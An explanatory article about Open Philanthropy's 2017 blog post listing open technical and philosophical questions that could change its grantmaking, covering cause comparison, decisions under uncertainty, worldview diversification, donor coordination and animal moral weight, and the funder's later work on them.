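# Open Philanthropy's 2017 list of technical and philosophical questions that might affect its grantmaking

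## What the post was and who published it

On 2 March 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, an organisation that works out where large donors can do the most good and recommends grants to them, published Luke Muehlhauser's *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking* (2017) on its blog. The post lists questions that the organisation's staff could not yet answer. They include technical questions, such as how a person's income relates to their well-being, and questions in moral philosophy, such as which animals matter for their own sake and how much. Muehlhauser collected them because he and his colleagues thought the answers could greatly change how the organisation gave and which fields it gave to.

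### Open Philanthropy in early 2017

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. GiveWell recommends charities with strong evidence behind them to donors of any size. In 2011 it opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, which could consider any giving opportunity in any sector. Labs partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and Asana (GiveWell 2017). GiveWell and Good Ventures renamed their joint venture the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014.

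Open Philanthropy legally separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017, according to *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (Karnofsky, 2017). Muehlhauser's post came out three months earlier, when GiveWell still legally employed the staff of both groups. Open Philanthropy has been called Coefficient Giving since 18 November 2025.

Open Philanthropy differed most from GiveWell in deliberately choosing which fields to fund before choosing any charity, a step it calls "strategic cause selection". It thought that the choice of field may well be the most important decision, whereas many funders pick a field out of personal passion and become analytical only within it. Open Philanthropy compares fields on three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness concerns how much philanthropic money the problem already attracts, since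 a dollar tends to go further where there are few other funders. Tractability is how much philanthropic funding can add to progress. Coefficient Giving (2025) gave these definitions when it announced its change of name from Open Philanthropy, but it was already using the three criteria in 2017.

Open Philanthropy also practised hits-based giving, which means accepting that many grants will fail so long as a few enormous successes make up for them. This approach compares grants by expected value, which is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. For example, one $1 million grant might be certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while another might have a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so the approach treats them as equally good. A funder that works this way cannot insist on strong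 evidence that a grant will succeed. It has to rely on judgement, much of which rests on beliefs that well-informed people dispute.

### Why the questions had become practical

By early 2017 Open Philanthropy was giving enough money for such beliefs to matter. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that it had recommended over $100 million of grants in 2016, up from under $20 million the year before. About $20 million went to criminal justice reform in the United States, about $15 million to farm animal welfare, a little over $21 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and roughly $11 million to reducing risks from advanced AI. The total excludes another $50 million that the staff recommended for GiveWell's top charities.

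The early results were measured in units that can't be converted into one another. One grantee, the Alliance for Safety and Justice, estimated that a bill it had worked on in Illinois would reduce the state's prison population by about 3,000 people. Farm animal groups had won cage-free pledges from American food companies, which would benefit more than 250 million hens a year once carried out. Karnofsky wrote that the work on AI had no tangible impact to point to yet, and that AI was a cause with a very long time horizon.

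The three criteria don't provide a way to compare benefits to prisoners with benefits to hens. Even importance, the most straightforward of the three, assumes an answer to a contested question, because counting the individuals a problem affects requires first deciding which beings count. Muehlhauser made this point about the funder's own procedure, in which asking how many individuals a dollar could benefit leads straight to asking who is owed moral concern.

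When Open Philanthropy was unsure how to weigh one cause against another, it often put off the comparison by giving substantially to each, up to the point where more money would achieve a good deal less. That rule is reasonable for a funder with more money than good opportunities, but it is less useful for deciding how fast each programme should grow. Karnofsky thought the organisation could fairly easily have raised its giving further, but he first wanted clearer thinking about which worldviews the staff found most plausible. A worldview here means a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving.

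A debatable belief had recently changed the funder's grantmaking. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky described how he came to treat AI risk as a priority. In 2012 he had published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small group that warned that powerful AI systems might pursue goals at odds with human values. Hardly anyone who seemed to have relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments, and Karnofsky inferred that the experts must have strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. From 2013 he met more people who worked in AI and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject but did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. Then the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made a similar case, and the criticisms Karnofsky saw did not persuade him. By early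 2015 he had concluded that the unpublished counterarguments did not exist. That year he also changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The funder's 2016 grants on AI risk included $500,000 for MIRI.

This is Karnofsky's recollection of his own reasoning, and he also gives other causes, such as improvements in how MIRI ran itself. But he had more influence over grants than most staff. A grant counted as recommended in 2016 once he and Tuna had approved it, and he wrote that Open Philanthropy had deliberately designed its process to give a few key individuals major weight. If one of them changed their mind about an abstract question, that could redirect millions of dollars within a year or two.

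### What Muehlhauser asked for

Muehlhauser was a staff researcher at Open Philanthropy. At the time he was preparing a report on moral patienthood, the question of which beings have interests that count morally for their own sake. One of the five groups of questions comes directly from that work. Later in 2017 he wrote the post "Reasoning Transparency", which Coefficient Giving still has on its site.

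A note at the top of the March post warns that it is aimed mainly at researchers and may be obscure to most of the blog's audience. Muehlhauser asked readers to tell Open Philanthropy about existing literature that would help with the questions, and about ways it could support further work on them. They could reply in the comments or write to the organisation directly. He did not mention a budget, deadline or prize.

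He chose questions by much the same criteria that the funder used to choose causes: importance, neglectedness and tractability. A question had to be capable of greatly affecting the funder's overall approach to giving or its choice of focus areas, the fields in which it makes grants over years. He also favoured questions that seemed relatively neglected and that scholars or scientists with the right expertise might be able to make progress on.

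Some of the questions meet the test of neglect better than others. On coordination between donors, Muehlhauser cited the economist S. Nageeb Ali, who had said that academics had done little or no research on the problem. On comparing causes, however, he acknowledged that the existing literature was often significant, and he was as open to a critical analysis of it as to new research. "Neglected" in that case seems to have meant that nobody had put the literature into a form a grantmaker could use.

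The list was not meant to be complete. Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that many other fundamental questions could in principle affect the funder's work. One reason the staff left questions out was their intuition that those questions had little potential to change decisions in a practical and substantial way. So the list reflects what a few people at one organisation guessed would be useful to them in early 2017, and a question's absence is only weak evidence that they thought it unimportant. For example, the moral value of the far future has no group of its own, yet Karnofsky said soon afterwards that the staff might investigate it further that year.

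The questions fall into five groups:

- Comparing causes: how should a funder weigh the expected good of a dollar spent in one field against a dollar spent in a quite different one?
- Deciding under uncertainty: is maximising expected value still the right method when the probabilities are little more than guesses?
- Worldview diversification: how should a funder divide its money among several worldviews when it finds each of them highly plausible?
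- Coordinating with other donors: what should a funder do when someone else might pay for the same project, and each would rather the other did?
- Moral patienthood and moral weight: which beings count morally for their own sake, and how much does a harm or benefit to one kind count against the same thing for another?

AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, appear in the group of questions on uncertainty. Summaries of the post sometimes wrongly list them as one of the five groups. Muehlhauser wrote that he put at least a 10% chance on transformative AI within 20 years and did not know what else he could do to narrow the estimate much. He used this as an example of one kind of uncertainty, alongside a coin toss and a friend who may or may not come to a party, and did not ask anyone to improve the forecast.

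### Questions as cruxes

People who describe lists like this one now often call the questions on them "cruxes". This use of the word comes from the rationality community, a loose network of people, much of it online, who try to improve how they reason and argue. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), one of the community's institutions, runs workshops on these skills and teaches a technique called double crux. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for a second claim B that they also disagree about and that both their positions depend on. In CFAR's example, A is that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. B is a crux for the person who believes A if finding B false would make them give up A. Once the two have found a B that is a crux for both of them, they can look at the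 evidence instead of repeating their conclusions. Sabien (2017), *Double crux*, is an essay on the technique, and the version on the forum LessWrong is dated 2 January 2017, two months before Muehlhauser's post.

The term's meaning has since broadened. On the EA Forum's *Crux* page, a crux is any belief that a person's view depends on, whether or not they are arguing with someone. (The forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.) The page's example is someone who works on AI safety because they expect transformative AI within a few decades, and who would switch to another problem if they stopped expecting it.

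Muehlhauser did not use the word "crux", so calling his questions cruxes is a reading in hindsight. Open Philanthropy was certainly close to the people who did use it, since its 2016 grants included $1.4 million for CFAR and another programme, SPARC. The label suits some of the questions better than others. Whether any animals are moral patients is a crux even by CFAR's strict definition, because without the view that at least some are, most of the reason for Open Philanthropy's farm animal grants disappears. A better model of income and well-being would change a number in a cost-effectiveness estimate, but whether that changed any grant would depend on how close the estimate had been to the threshold for funding.

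### What the funder thought it gained by publishing

On 23 February, a week before Muehlhauser's post, Karnofsky (2017) explained in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* why he now expected less from this kind of openness. He began with his own 2007 blog post, in which he accused large foundations that kept their reasoning confidential of "the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time". He had believed then that insight on any topic is widely scattered and that nobody can predict who will have something useful to add, so the best way to find the truth was to publish everything in detail and invite anyone to comment. He had also believed that foundations risked little by doing so, since they do not answer to the public.

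After almost ten years of publishing, he saw less benefit in it and greater drawbacks than he had expected. He struggled to think of cases, particularly recent ones, in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed the organisation's views. Valuable criticism came from a fairly small set of people who followed the work closely and usually already had some relationship with the staff. A good reputation helps with hiring, keeping staff and getting access to experts, and he thought that a lot of people quote such writing in bad faith to draw attention. Careless public writing could also damage relations with the people who gave the best feedback, and he had less time than before.

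Karnofsky recognised that a sceptic could explain this more simply by saying that he had valued openness as an outsider who lacked information, and valued it less as an insider who could get what he wanted privately. He agreed that this was part of the explanation but thought the other reasons mattered more. He relied on his memory of which comments had been useful, without a count, and allowed that the organisation might be at fault for failing to learn from outside critics.

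He still thought publishing was worthwhile. It made him clarify his thinking and showed him which parts were most controversial. It also attracted people who shared the organisation's values, some of whom later became the informed critics it relied on. Several readers replied that he had left out the main beneficiaries. One argued that as an organisation gains expertise, its writing becomes less useful to itself and more useful to everyone else. Another said the organisation's published research had saved them months of duplicated work.

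In light of this essay, Muehlhauser's invitation looks less like the old appeal to everyone. He addressed researchers and asked them for literature and for work to support, rather than the opinions an ordinary open thread would have collected. The comment section was also where strangers could count on an answer, since Karnofsky had promised that staff would reply to any direct question posted there. Still, if Karnofsky was right about where useful feedback came from, the funder had little reason to expect much from people it did not already know.

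### Public response

Little public response to the post is on record, and most of it consists of people sharing the post. Gertler (2019) asked in February 2019 for research questions that people could take up, in *What are some lists of open questions in effective altruism?*, and gave the post as one of four examples he already knew. It also appears in Aird's *A central directory for open research questions* and in a *List of lists of EA-related open philosophy research questions*, which includes another list by Muehlhauser, of studies that might clarify the strategic picture around superintelligent AI. These listings show that people thought the questions worth finding, but not that anyone worked on them.

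The clearest early reaction came from Open Philanthropy itself. In his plan for 2017, Karnofsky referred to the "fundamental questions we listed recently" and wrote that the year's work would probably take up several of them. He named four of the five groups of questions, leaving out coordination with other donors.

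## How the post states its questions

Muehlhauser began each of the five groups of questions with an existing practice that Open Philanthropy or GiveWell did not fully trust. Four of the groups end with a list of example questions, nineteen in all. The group on moral patienthood has no list because he was saving those questions for his report on the subject.

### Comparing causes

GiveWell had to compare charities that do quite different things. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which hands out bednets, mainly saves lives, while GiveDirectly sends cash to very poor households. To put them on one scale, GiveWell asked its staff for ethical judgements. It asked how many disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averting a young child's death is worth, where one DALY is a health loss equal to one year of healthy life. It also asked for how many years a person's income would have to be one natural-log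 unit higher (about 2.7 times as large) to be worth as much as averting one DALY. GiveWell then used the median answers in its cost-effectiveness estimates.

In GiveWell's *AMF and Population Ethics* (2016), Ajeya Cotra reported that the median staff values that year were about 8 DALYs for averting a young child's death and three years of the higher income for averting one DALY. One year of the higher income was therefore worth 1/24 of a young child's life. The median staff member also placed four times as much value on averting the death of someone aged five or over as on averting a young child's death. Cotra used these weights to calculate what $37,391 would achieve at AMF: about 4.08 young lives saved, one older life that counts as 4, and income gains that count as 3.12. These add up to 11.2, so AMF achieved the equivalent of saving one young child for roughly $3,340.

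A year earlier, a child's death had counted as about 35 DALYs. At three years of higher income per DALY, the change cuts the value of saving a child from 105 such years to 24. Cotra thought some staff had moved away from counting years of life lost towards a looser judgement, which could include parents' grief or the idea that a very young child has less of an interest in its own future. She did not attribute the change to new evidence about malaria. Individual answers ranged from 3 to 26, according to a forum exchange titled *What is the difference between the deprivationist view and the QALY-equivalent of saving a 5-year old's life?* A median does not show that spread. *Measuring Good Better*, a discussion on the EA Forum, adds that a median can shift sharply when the staff changes.

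Muehlhauser suspected that Open Philanthropy's own comparisons had even more room for improvement, since most of them were intuitive. One exception involved a grant to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Staff modelled the think tank's work as extra dollars reaching the global poor, which they could compare directly with GiveDirectly's transfers.

To value money that goes to richer people, the funder used a logarithmic model of income, in which a given percentage rise is worth the same to everyone. An extra dollar raises an income of $50,000 by 0.002% and an income of $500 by 0.2%, so it is worth 100 times as much to the poorer person. Karnofsky's *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later* (2015) put the average American income at about 100 times what GiveDirectly's recipients consume. Grants that mainly benefited Americans therefore had to return more than $100 for each dollar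 spent.

Muehlhauser asked how convincing the usual arguments for this model are, and whether there is a better one that is as easy to use. He also noted that some estimates, such as the one for a campaign to close the Rikers Island jail in New York, count savings to taxpayers. The model values those savings at 1/100 of what the same money would be worth to the very poor, yet part of the US federal budget pays for science, which benefits people everywhere. If one cent of each saved dollar did as much good as a cash transfer to the very poor, the value of that dollar would roughly double.

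Other questions in this group concern age-weighting, which means giving a year of life more weight at some ages than at others, and the "disability paradox", the finding that many disabled people rate their own lives much higher than other people expect. Muehlhauser also wanted ways to estimate the value of scientific research, and to compare a small, hard-to-measure reduction in the risk of a catastrophe with the benefits of an ordinary grant.

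### Deciding under uncertainty

Muehlhauser set out five cases in which a person might state a probability:

- He is 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads.
- He is 50% confident that a friend will come to a party, based on the friend's record, and could improve the estimate by phoning him.
- He has a rough forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and no such easy way to improve it.
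- He would bet on chimpanzees being conscious at odds that imply more than 85% confidence, though he is not clear what he means by "conscious" and barely knows what would count as evidence.
- A stranger asks him for five dollars and promises to use magic powers to benefit trillions of beings. Philosophers call this case Pascal's mugging.

Most people who study decisions accept that maximising expected value is the right method for the coin. Muehlhauser was unsure about the other four.

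In the mugging case, suppose the person asked for five dollars is 99.99999% sure that the stranger's claim is false. That leaves a 1 in 10 million chance that it is true, and 1 in 10 million of a trillion beings is 100,000 beings. Five dollars would therefore help 100,000 beings in expectation, far more than the same money could help through any real charity. If the person is more sceptical, the stranger can make up for it by promising to help more beings. Yet few people think that anyone should pay. Muehlhauser asked whether a single set of principles could give sensible answers in all five cases.

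He called the problem "methodological rather than simply philosophical". He and his colleagues were fairly comfortable with a broadly Bayesian view, in which the right set of conditional probabilities can capture all the uncertainty that matters. They doubted the usual way of getting those probabilities, which is to ask yourself how likely something seems. In the last three cases, that may leave out much of what a person knows. Karnofsky (2016) had already made the similar point, in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, that someone can think probability is the best framework for uncertainty and still prefer rules of thumb to probabilities found by introspection.

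Karnofsky faced this difficulty in that piece when he weighed gifts to GiveWell's top charities against saving the money for the "last dollar" Good Ventures would ever spend. He imagined four ways in which the last dollar might turn out to be five times as good as a gift to those charities, and gave each an independent 10% chance. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The expected value of saving is therefore about 1.7 times that of giving, even if the last dollar would otherwise achieve nothing. On its own, this calculation implied giving the charities as little as possible. Karnofsky still recommended $50 million, partly because he did not want to cut drastically on the basis of such unstable views.

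The group also includes a question about "cluelessness", especially the complex kind defined in Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping an old lady across the road slightly changes when other people meet and conceive children, and one of those children could become a dictator. But not helping her is just as likely to have that result, so Greaves thinks such possibilities cancel out in expectation. Complex cluelessness, by contrast, arises when there are some reasons to think one act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be substantially better than another's, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them up.

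Greaves's example is AMF. The usual estimate counts the benefit to a child of living for perhaps another 60 years. Saving children also changes the size of the population, and the effects of that could be larger than the benefit to the child. There are reasonable arguments both that these effects would be good and that they would be bad. Research can settle part of this. Cotra cited a study in Uttar Pradesh, India, which estimated that parents have 0.37 to 0.52 extra births after losing a baby under one month old. Such figures help predict the size of the population, but they can't show whether a larger one is better.

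Greaves suggests that a clueless person might hold a set of probability functions instead of one. Suppose some functions favour donating and others favour keeping the money. A lenient rule forbids an act only if every function favours some alternative, so it permits both choices. A strict rule forbids an act if any function favours an alternative, so it permits neither. A grantmaker would get no help from either rule. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes.

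### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy had published its case for worldview diversification in December 2016. The post began with the strongest reason against diversifying, that some worldviews may be vastly better guides to giving than others. GiveWell estimated that AMF could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, the campaigns provide the equivalent of a year of hen life for a cent. That makes them 10,000 times as good as AMF for someone who values hen and human life equally, but worthless for someone who thinks chickens do not suffer in a way that matters morally. A funder that cares only about expected value might therefore put all its money behind its best guess.

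Open Philanthropy's main reply was that returns diminish. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others, and that giving a worldview ten times as much money does only twice as much good. Let X be the good that a tenth of the money does under one of the other nine. Splitting the money equally achieves 5X + 9X = 14X, while giving it all to the best worldview achieves 2 × 5X = 10X.

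This result depends heavily on assuming that the best worldview is only five times as good. If it is *k* times as good, spreading the money achieves (*k* + 9)X and concentrating it achieves 2*k*X, so concentrating achieves more when *k* is above 9. The comparison with hens involves a factor of at least 100 for anyone who values a human year at up to 100 times a hen's. Open Philanthropy accepted that a difference of orders of magnitude would probably defeat the argument for spreading. But after allowing for doubts about the whole way of modelling expected value, it tended to see the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable. It found this uncertainty difficult to model formally, so the argument depends on a judgement of rough comparability that the arithmetic cannot support.

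The funder also had an argument from fairness. People with different values might agree, before knowing which of them would be rich, that whoever ended up with most of the money should fund the others' causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On the same assumptions, the rich person would achieve half as much for their own cause, while the others would be far better off. More practically, having staff in several fields would let the funder quickly expand its work in any of them if its views changed.

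These arguments support dividing the money among worldviews but don't establish how much each should get. Open Philanthropy said it had not worked out many details or thoroughly considered which worldviews it found most compelling. Where it could, it roughly compared grants with cash transfers. Otherwise, it often asked whether a grant seemed likely to strengthen the community working on a cause. Muehlhauser asked what the December case had overlooked and whether a formal or semi-formal framework could improve on these intuitions. He also asked what approach to moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral views are correct, is most reasonable.

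### Coordinating with other donors

Suppose that Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to do so, they can give their own money to something else, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait. Karnofsky's *Donor Coordination and the "Giver's Dilemma"* (2014) proposes that they be honest with each other and each pay half.

In a real case that year, a donor privately told GiveWell that they would give $1 million to SCI, one of its top charities. GiveWell thought SCI should get about $6.3 million in total. If it took the promised gift into account, it would ask other donors for $1 million less, and SCI would end up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the giving season, SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between the two, at $6.8 million.

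A foundation can't negotiate like this with thousands of small donors. Karnofsky described three other approaches in 2015:

- Funging: Good Ventures waits to see what other people give and then fills the rest of the gap. The charity gets all it needs, but each dollar from a small donor merely saves Good Ventures a dollar, so small donors have a reason to stop giving.
- Matching: Good Ventures gives a dollar for every dollar that others give. Small donors have more reason to give, but their choices then determine how much Good Ventures spends and where.
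- Splitting: Good Ventures commits to a fair share of the gap and gives that amount whatever others do. This does not discourage other donors, but part of the gap may stay open.

Karnofsky chose splitting that year. He recommended that Good Ventures fully fund the most valuable needs and cover about half of the total for the wider set of good opportunities. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), Ali said he had not come across splitting before but found it defensible, partly because the large donor moves first and gives the others a clear goal. He also warned that under funging, small donors would eventually realise their gifts made no difference.

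*Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) raises a problem with splitting when an unfilled gap carries over to the next year. Suppose Good Ventures pays half of each year's gap. An extra dollar from a small donor this year makes next year's gap a dollar smaller, so Good Ventures then gives 50 cents less.

Open Philanthropy also tried not to provide more than half of any organisation's funding, so that no grantee would depend on it too much. Sometimes it filled a funding gap only until it matched all the other donors combined. Muehlhauser worried that this would encourage some donors to give early and others to wait. Suppose an organisation needs $1 million and other donors have given $300,000. Open Philanthropy will add only $300,000. Someone with another $100,000 should give it first, because that raises the match to $400,000. But if other donors have already given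 $600,000, Open Philanthropy can provide the remaining $400,000 without reaching its limit. The same person should then wait, let Open Philanthropy fill the gap, and spend the $100,000 elsewhere.

Muehlhauser asked how serious these incentives are. He also wanted to know how best to negotiate with another funder, depending on its size, its values and how easy it is to talk to. Karnofsky had mixed feelings about the subject. He wrote in December 2016 that he had spent too much of the year on coordination, and that the value of the last dollar was a more important question.

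### Moral patienthood and moral weight

Muehlhauser asked which animals are moral patients and how anyone can benefit them. The answer to the second question depends on what well-being is. If well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, a hen benefits from leaving her cage only if she feels better. If well-being consists of getting what one wants, it matters whether she wants to do things the cage prevents.

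He also asked how to weigh the death or suffering of one kind of animal against that of another. Knowing whether an animal is a moral patient doesn't settle this question of moral weight. Someone could be 85% sure that chimpanzees are moral patients without knowing whether their suffering would then count half as much as a human's or a hundredth as much. The expected weight is 0.425 in the first case and 0.0085 in the second. Muehlhauser's forthcoming report would not examine moral weight. Karnofsky thought significant progress on weighing animals against humans could take several years or more, though the answer might conceivably redirect billions of dollars.

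### How well the questions work as cruxes

To work well as a crux, a question should identify a decision and the answer that would change it. It should also be possible to answer the question and to tell when it has been answered. These four tests are stricter than the standards Muehlhauser set himself, and most of his questions fail at least one. Many aren't tied to a particular decision, and none includes what Open Philanthropy would do if it got a particular answer.

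The question about matching other donors up to half of an organisation's budget is one of the strongest because it concerns a specific practice, and Muehlhauser made it fairly clear that finding "highly problematic incentives" would count against it. A game theorist could work out which donors gain by waiting, and Ali had said that theoretical work on such issues might be useful. The question's main weakness is that Muehlhauser did not say how bad the incentives would have to be.

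His question about how to compare the death or suffering of humans with that of other species is much weaker, although more money may depend on it. He does not name a decision that the answer would affect or say which answers would matter. Philosophers could work on the question for decades without agreeing that they had answered it.

A threshold would improve the question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $1 million could buy 5,000 years of healthy human life or the equivalent of 20 million years of hen life. The hen grant does more good if a hen's year is worth more than 5,000 ÷ 20,000,000, or 1/4,000, of a human's. Muehlhauser could have asked: "Is the moral weight of a hen above 1/4,000? If it probably is, we will make the hen grant. Otherwise, we will make the human one." A researcher could answer that without finding the exact weight.

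Open Philanthropy's December estimates of $100 for a human year and one cent for a hen year imply that the hen grant is better if a hen year counts for more than 1/10,000 of a human year. In the same post, Open Philanthropy gave an example of how someone might quantify their uncertainty: a 10% chance that chickens should count 10% as much as humans. Even if chickens otherwise count for nothing, their expected weight is then 1/100, which is 100 times the threshold. A funder that accepted this number and simply maximised expected value would have backed the hens. Open Philanthropy held back because it did not trust calculations of this kind. The crux for this pair of grants may therefore have been how to decide under uncertainty, more than how much a hen matters.

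In Muehlhauser's defence, he wrote the list to attract scholars, not to bind the funder. A philosopher may want to spend years on how to compare suffering across species, but is unlikely to care about a threshold that changes with the cost of a campaign. A promise to move money as soon as a question was answered would also have conflicted with Karnofsky's wish to review the division of money between causes only about once a year, and to make any cuts slowly so that grantees could plan. These are good reasons not to make commitments, but Muehlhauser could have included a threshold without promising to act on it. Researchers could then have seen whether the funder needed to know a hen's moral weight to within 10% or only to within a factor of 100.

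## What the funder did about the five groups of questions

### Moral patienthood and the decision on fish

Open Philanthropy first published an answer on moral patienthood. On 6 June 2017, three months after the list came out, Muehlhauser (2017) wrote in *New Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* that he thought mammals, birds and fishes were more likely than not to be conscious, and that insects were unlikely to be. His full study, *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, is about 485 pages long.

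He examined only one possible ground for moral concern, phenomenal consciousness, which means having any subjective experience at all. He was not a specialist and did not try to persuade specialists. He assumed that consciousness is physical, that it depends on how a system processes information, not what it is made of, and that it has no sharp boundary. No existing theory of consciousness satisfied him, so he compared species by how long ago they shared an ancestor with humans, how much their brains resemble human ones, how sophisticated their behaviour seems, and how many neurons they have.

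He had no formula for combining the four. He wrote down the probabilities that felt right, asked himself what had influenced them, and adjusted them a little. The table gives some of his inputs and his results, including his figures for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

| | Last common ancestor with humans (million years ago) | Neurons | Probability of consciousness | Probability of a kind he would care about morally |
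|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 6.7 | about 28 billion | 85% | 90% |
| Cow | 96.5 | about 10 billion | 75% | 80% |
| Chicken | 311.9 | about 221 million | 70% | 80% |
| Rainbow trout | 453.3 | about 12 million | 60% | 70% |
| Fruit fly | 796.6 | 120,000 | 10% | 25% |
| Gazami crab | 796.6 | about 100,000 | 7% | 20% |
| AlphaGo | n/a | n/a | under 5% | under 5% |

Several of the neuron counts are guesses. The probabilities are closer to 50% than many experts' would be, because he trusted published studies less than most scientists do. He had no evidence that his judgements about consciousness were well calibrated, and didn't think anyone else did either.

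Muehlhauser had begun with some hope of finding a good reason to draw a line between kinds of animal, such as between those with a cortex and those without. He found none that held up, so he could not justify a large gap between chickens and fish. By his estimates, a trout is seven-eighths as likely as a chicken to have the kind of consciousness he cares about. Humans also kill far more fish than chickens, and some ways of helping fish looked fairly cheap. He reported that, for these reasons, Open Philanthropy had decided some months earlier to start looking into grants for fish welfare.

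Muehlhauser (2022) wrote in *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* that the study had helped the funder decide to expand its animal grants to fish. The funder's review of 2021 lists a major grant to Compassion in World Farming that included work on fish. This is the clearest documented case of any of the five groups of questions affecting a decision. The work began before the March post, since Muehlhauser was already recording his probabilities in July 2016.

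Open Philanthropy also skipped two of the questions. Muehlhauser said he was "genuinely unsure" whether anyone should act on probabilities like his, and he had not studied moral weight, which he thought could still overturn the case for helping fish. Open Philanthropy went ahead because its approach allowed for bets on the possibility that fish matter.

The list of further research that he had promised in March is more usable than the March questions, because a researcher could finish any of the projects on it and know that it was finished. He wanted researchers to count neurons in many more species, and experts to compile a reference book on which animals show which possible signs of consciousness. He also proposed a survey of consciousness experts with a high response rate. His most unusual suggestion was to write a series of increasingly complex computer programs and explain to philosophers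 and scientists how each one works. After each explanation, they would vote silently on whether the program was conscious and whether it was a moral patient.

### Moral weight

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy published an update by Karnofsky on how it planned to divide its money. He reported that Muehlhauser had not been comfortable publishing even his roughest guesses about moral weight. Karnofsky instead used two broad positions. Under an "animal-inclusive" view, most of the fish, birds and mammals that a funder could help have at least 1% of a human's moral weight, while under a "human-centric" view they in effect have none.

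In March 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $315,500 over two years to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to study the question (Good Ventures, *Rethink Priorities — Moral Patienthood and Moral Weight Research*, 2021). It hoped the results would help it compare opportunities within farm animal welfare, set priorities across causes and update the assumptions behind worldview diversification. Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project examines how the capacity for welfare differs between farmed species, and Open Philanthropy added $15,000 to make a book on it free to read. These aims were stated when the grants were made, so they don't show that the results affected later funding.

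Karnofsky's update contains an objection that applies to any attempt to settle the matter with a number. The same beliefs can lead to opposite decisions, depending on the unit of measurement. Suppose someone thinks a chicken is equally likely to count 1% as much as a human or not at all, and must choose between a grant that helps 300,000 chickens and one that helps 1,000 people by the same amount each. In human units, a chicken's expected weight is 0.5%, so the grant for chickens is equivalent to helping 1,500 people and wins. In chicken units, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. The average is also astronomical, so the grant for humans wins.

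Karnofsky found human units more intuitive, because the animal-inclusive view seems to imply that more is at stake in the world. But he knew of no clear principle for choosing between the two methods. Better estimates of what chickens can feel would narrow the range of plausible weights but would not settle which method to use. Some people hold the human-centric view because they believe humans have special obligations to one another, so discoveries about chickens would not change their minds.

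### Comparing causes

The funder's comparisons between causes changed most for causes that help people alive today. Its old standard, the "100x bar", was a hundredfold return, equal to that of cash transfers to the very poor. In 2019, Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* explained why that standard had become too low.

GiveWell was now finding charities that it rated 5 to 15 times as good as cash transfers. By the end of 2018 it had seven of them, which could absorb $290 million in the short term, up from three that could absorb about $145 million in 2015. A dollar given to these charities, the realistic alternative to any other grant, was therefore worth 500 to 1,500 times as much as a dollar given to an average American. The funder rounded this to 1,000x.

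Staff then looked back at 33 of the larger grants in US policy and scientific research, worth $73 million in all, for which programme officers had made rough estimates beforehand. All 33 were estimated at over 100x, but only eight at 1,000x or more. Those eight were worth about $32 million, and one grant to Target Malaria made up more than half of that. The estimates were probably too generous, since the officers already wanted to recommend the grants.

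The count makes the result look worse than it was, because the average estimate weighted by dollars was slightly above 1,000x, and hits-based giving expects a few grants to make up for the rest. Open Philanthropy also noted that someone who values income differently, or feels a stronger duty to fellow citizens, would rate the American work more highly. It planned no rapid changes. On Muehlhauser's question about the logarithmic model of income, it said only that surveys of life satisfaction made the model a plausible starting point and that there were credible arguments for adjusting it in either direction.

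In November 2021, Open Philanthropy revised its framework and updated the value it places on a DALY and its threshold for funding. Devex's *Open Philanthropy’s new rules of giving* reported that gains in life expectancy now counted for more relative to income. Open Philanthropy expected that it might have to raise the threshold again as it found more good opportunities. The framework covers only benefits to humans, so it does not address Muehlhauser's question of how to compare the suffering of humans with that of other species. For farm animals and the far future, the funder kept to worldview diversification and did not try to put everything on one scale.

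Plant (2022), in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework*, argued that in practice the framework weighs just two things, raising incomes and adding years of life. Alexander Berger, by then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, replied, and Plant understood him to mean that the funder would engage with philosophy only where it affected decisions. Plant agreed with that standard and thought the philosophy sometimes met it, since a philosophical disagreement was why the funder had split its giving into separate portfolios.

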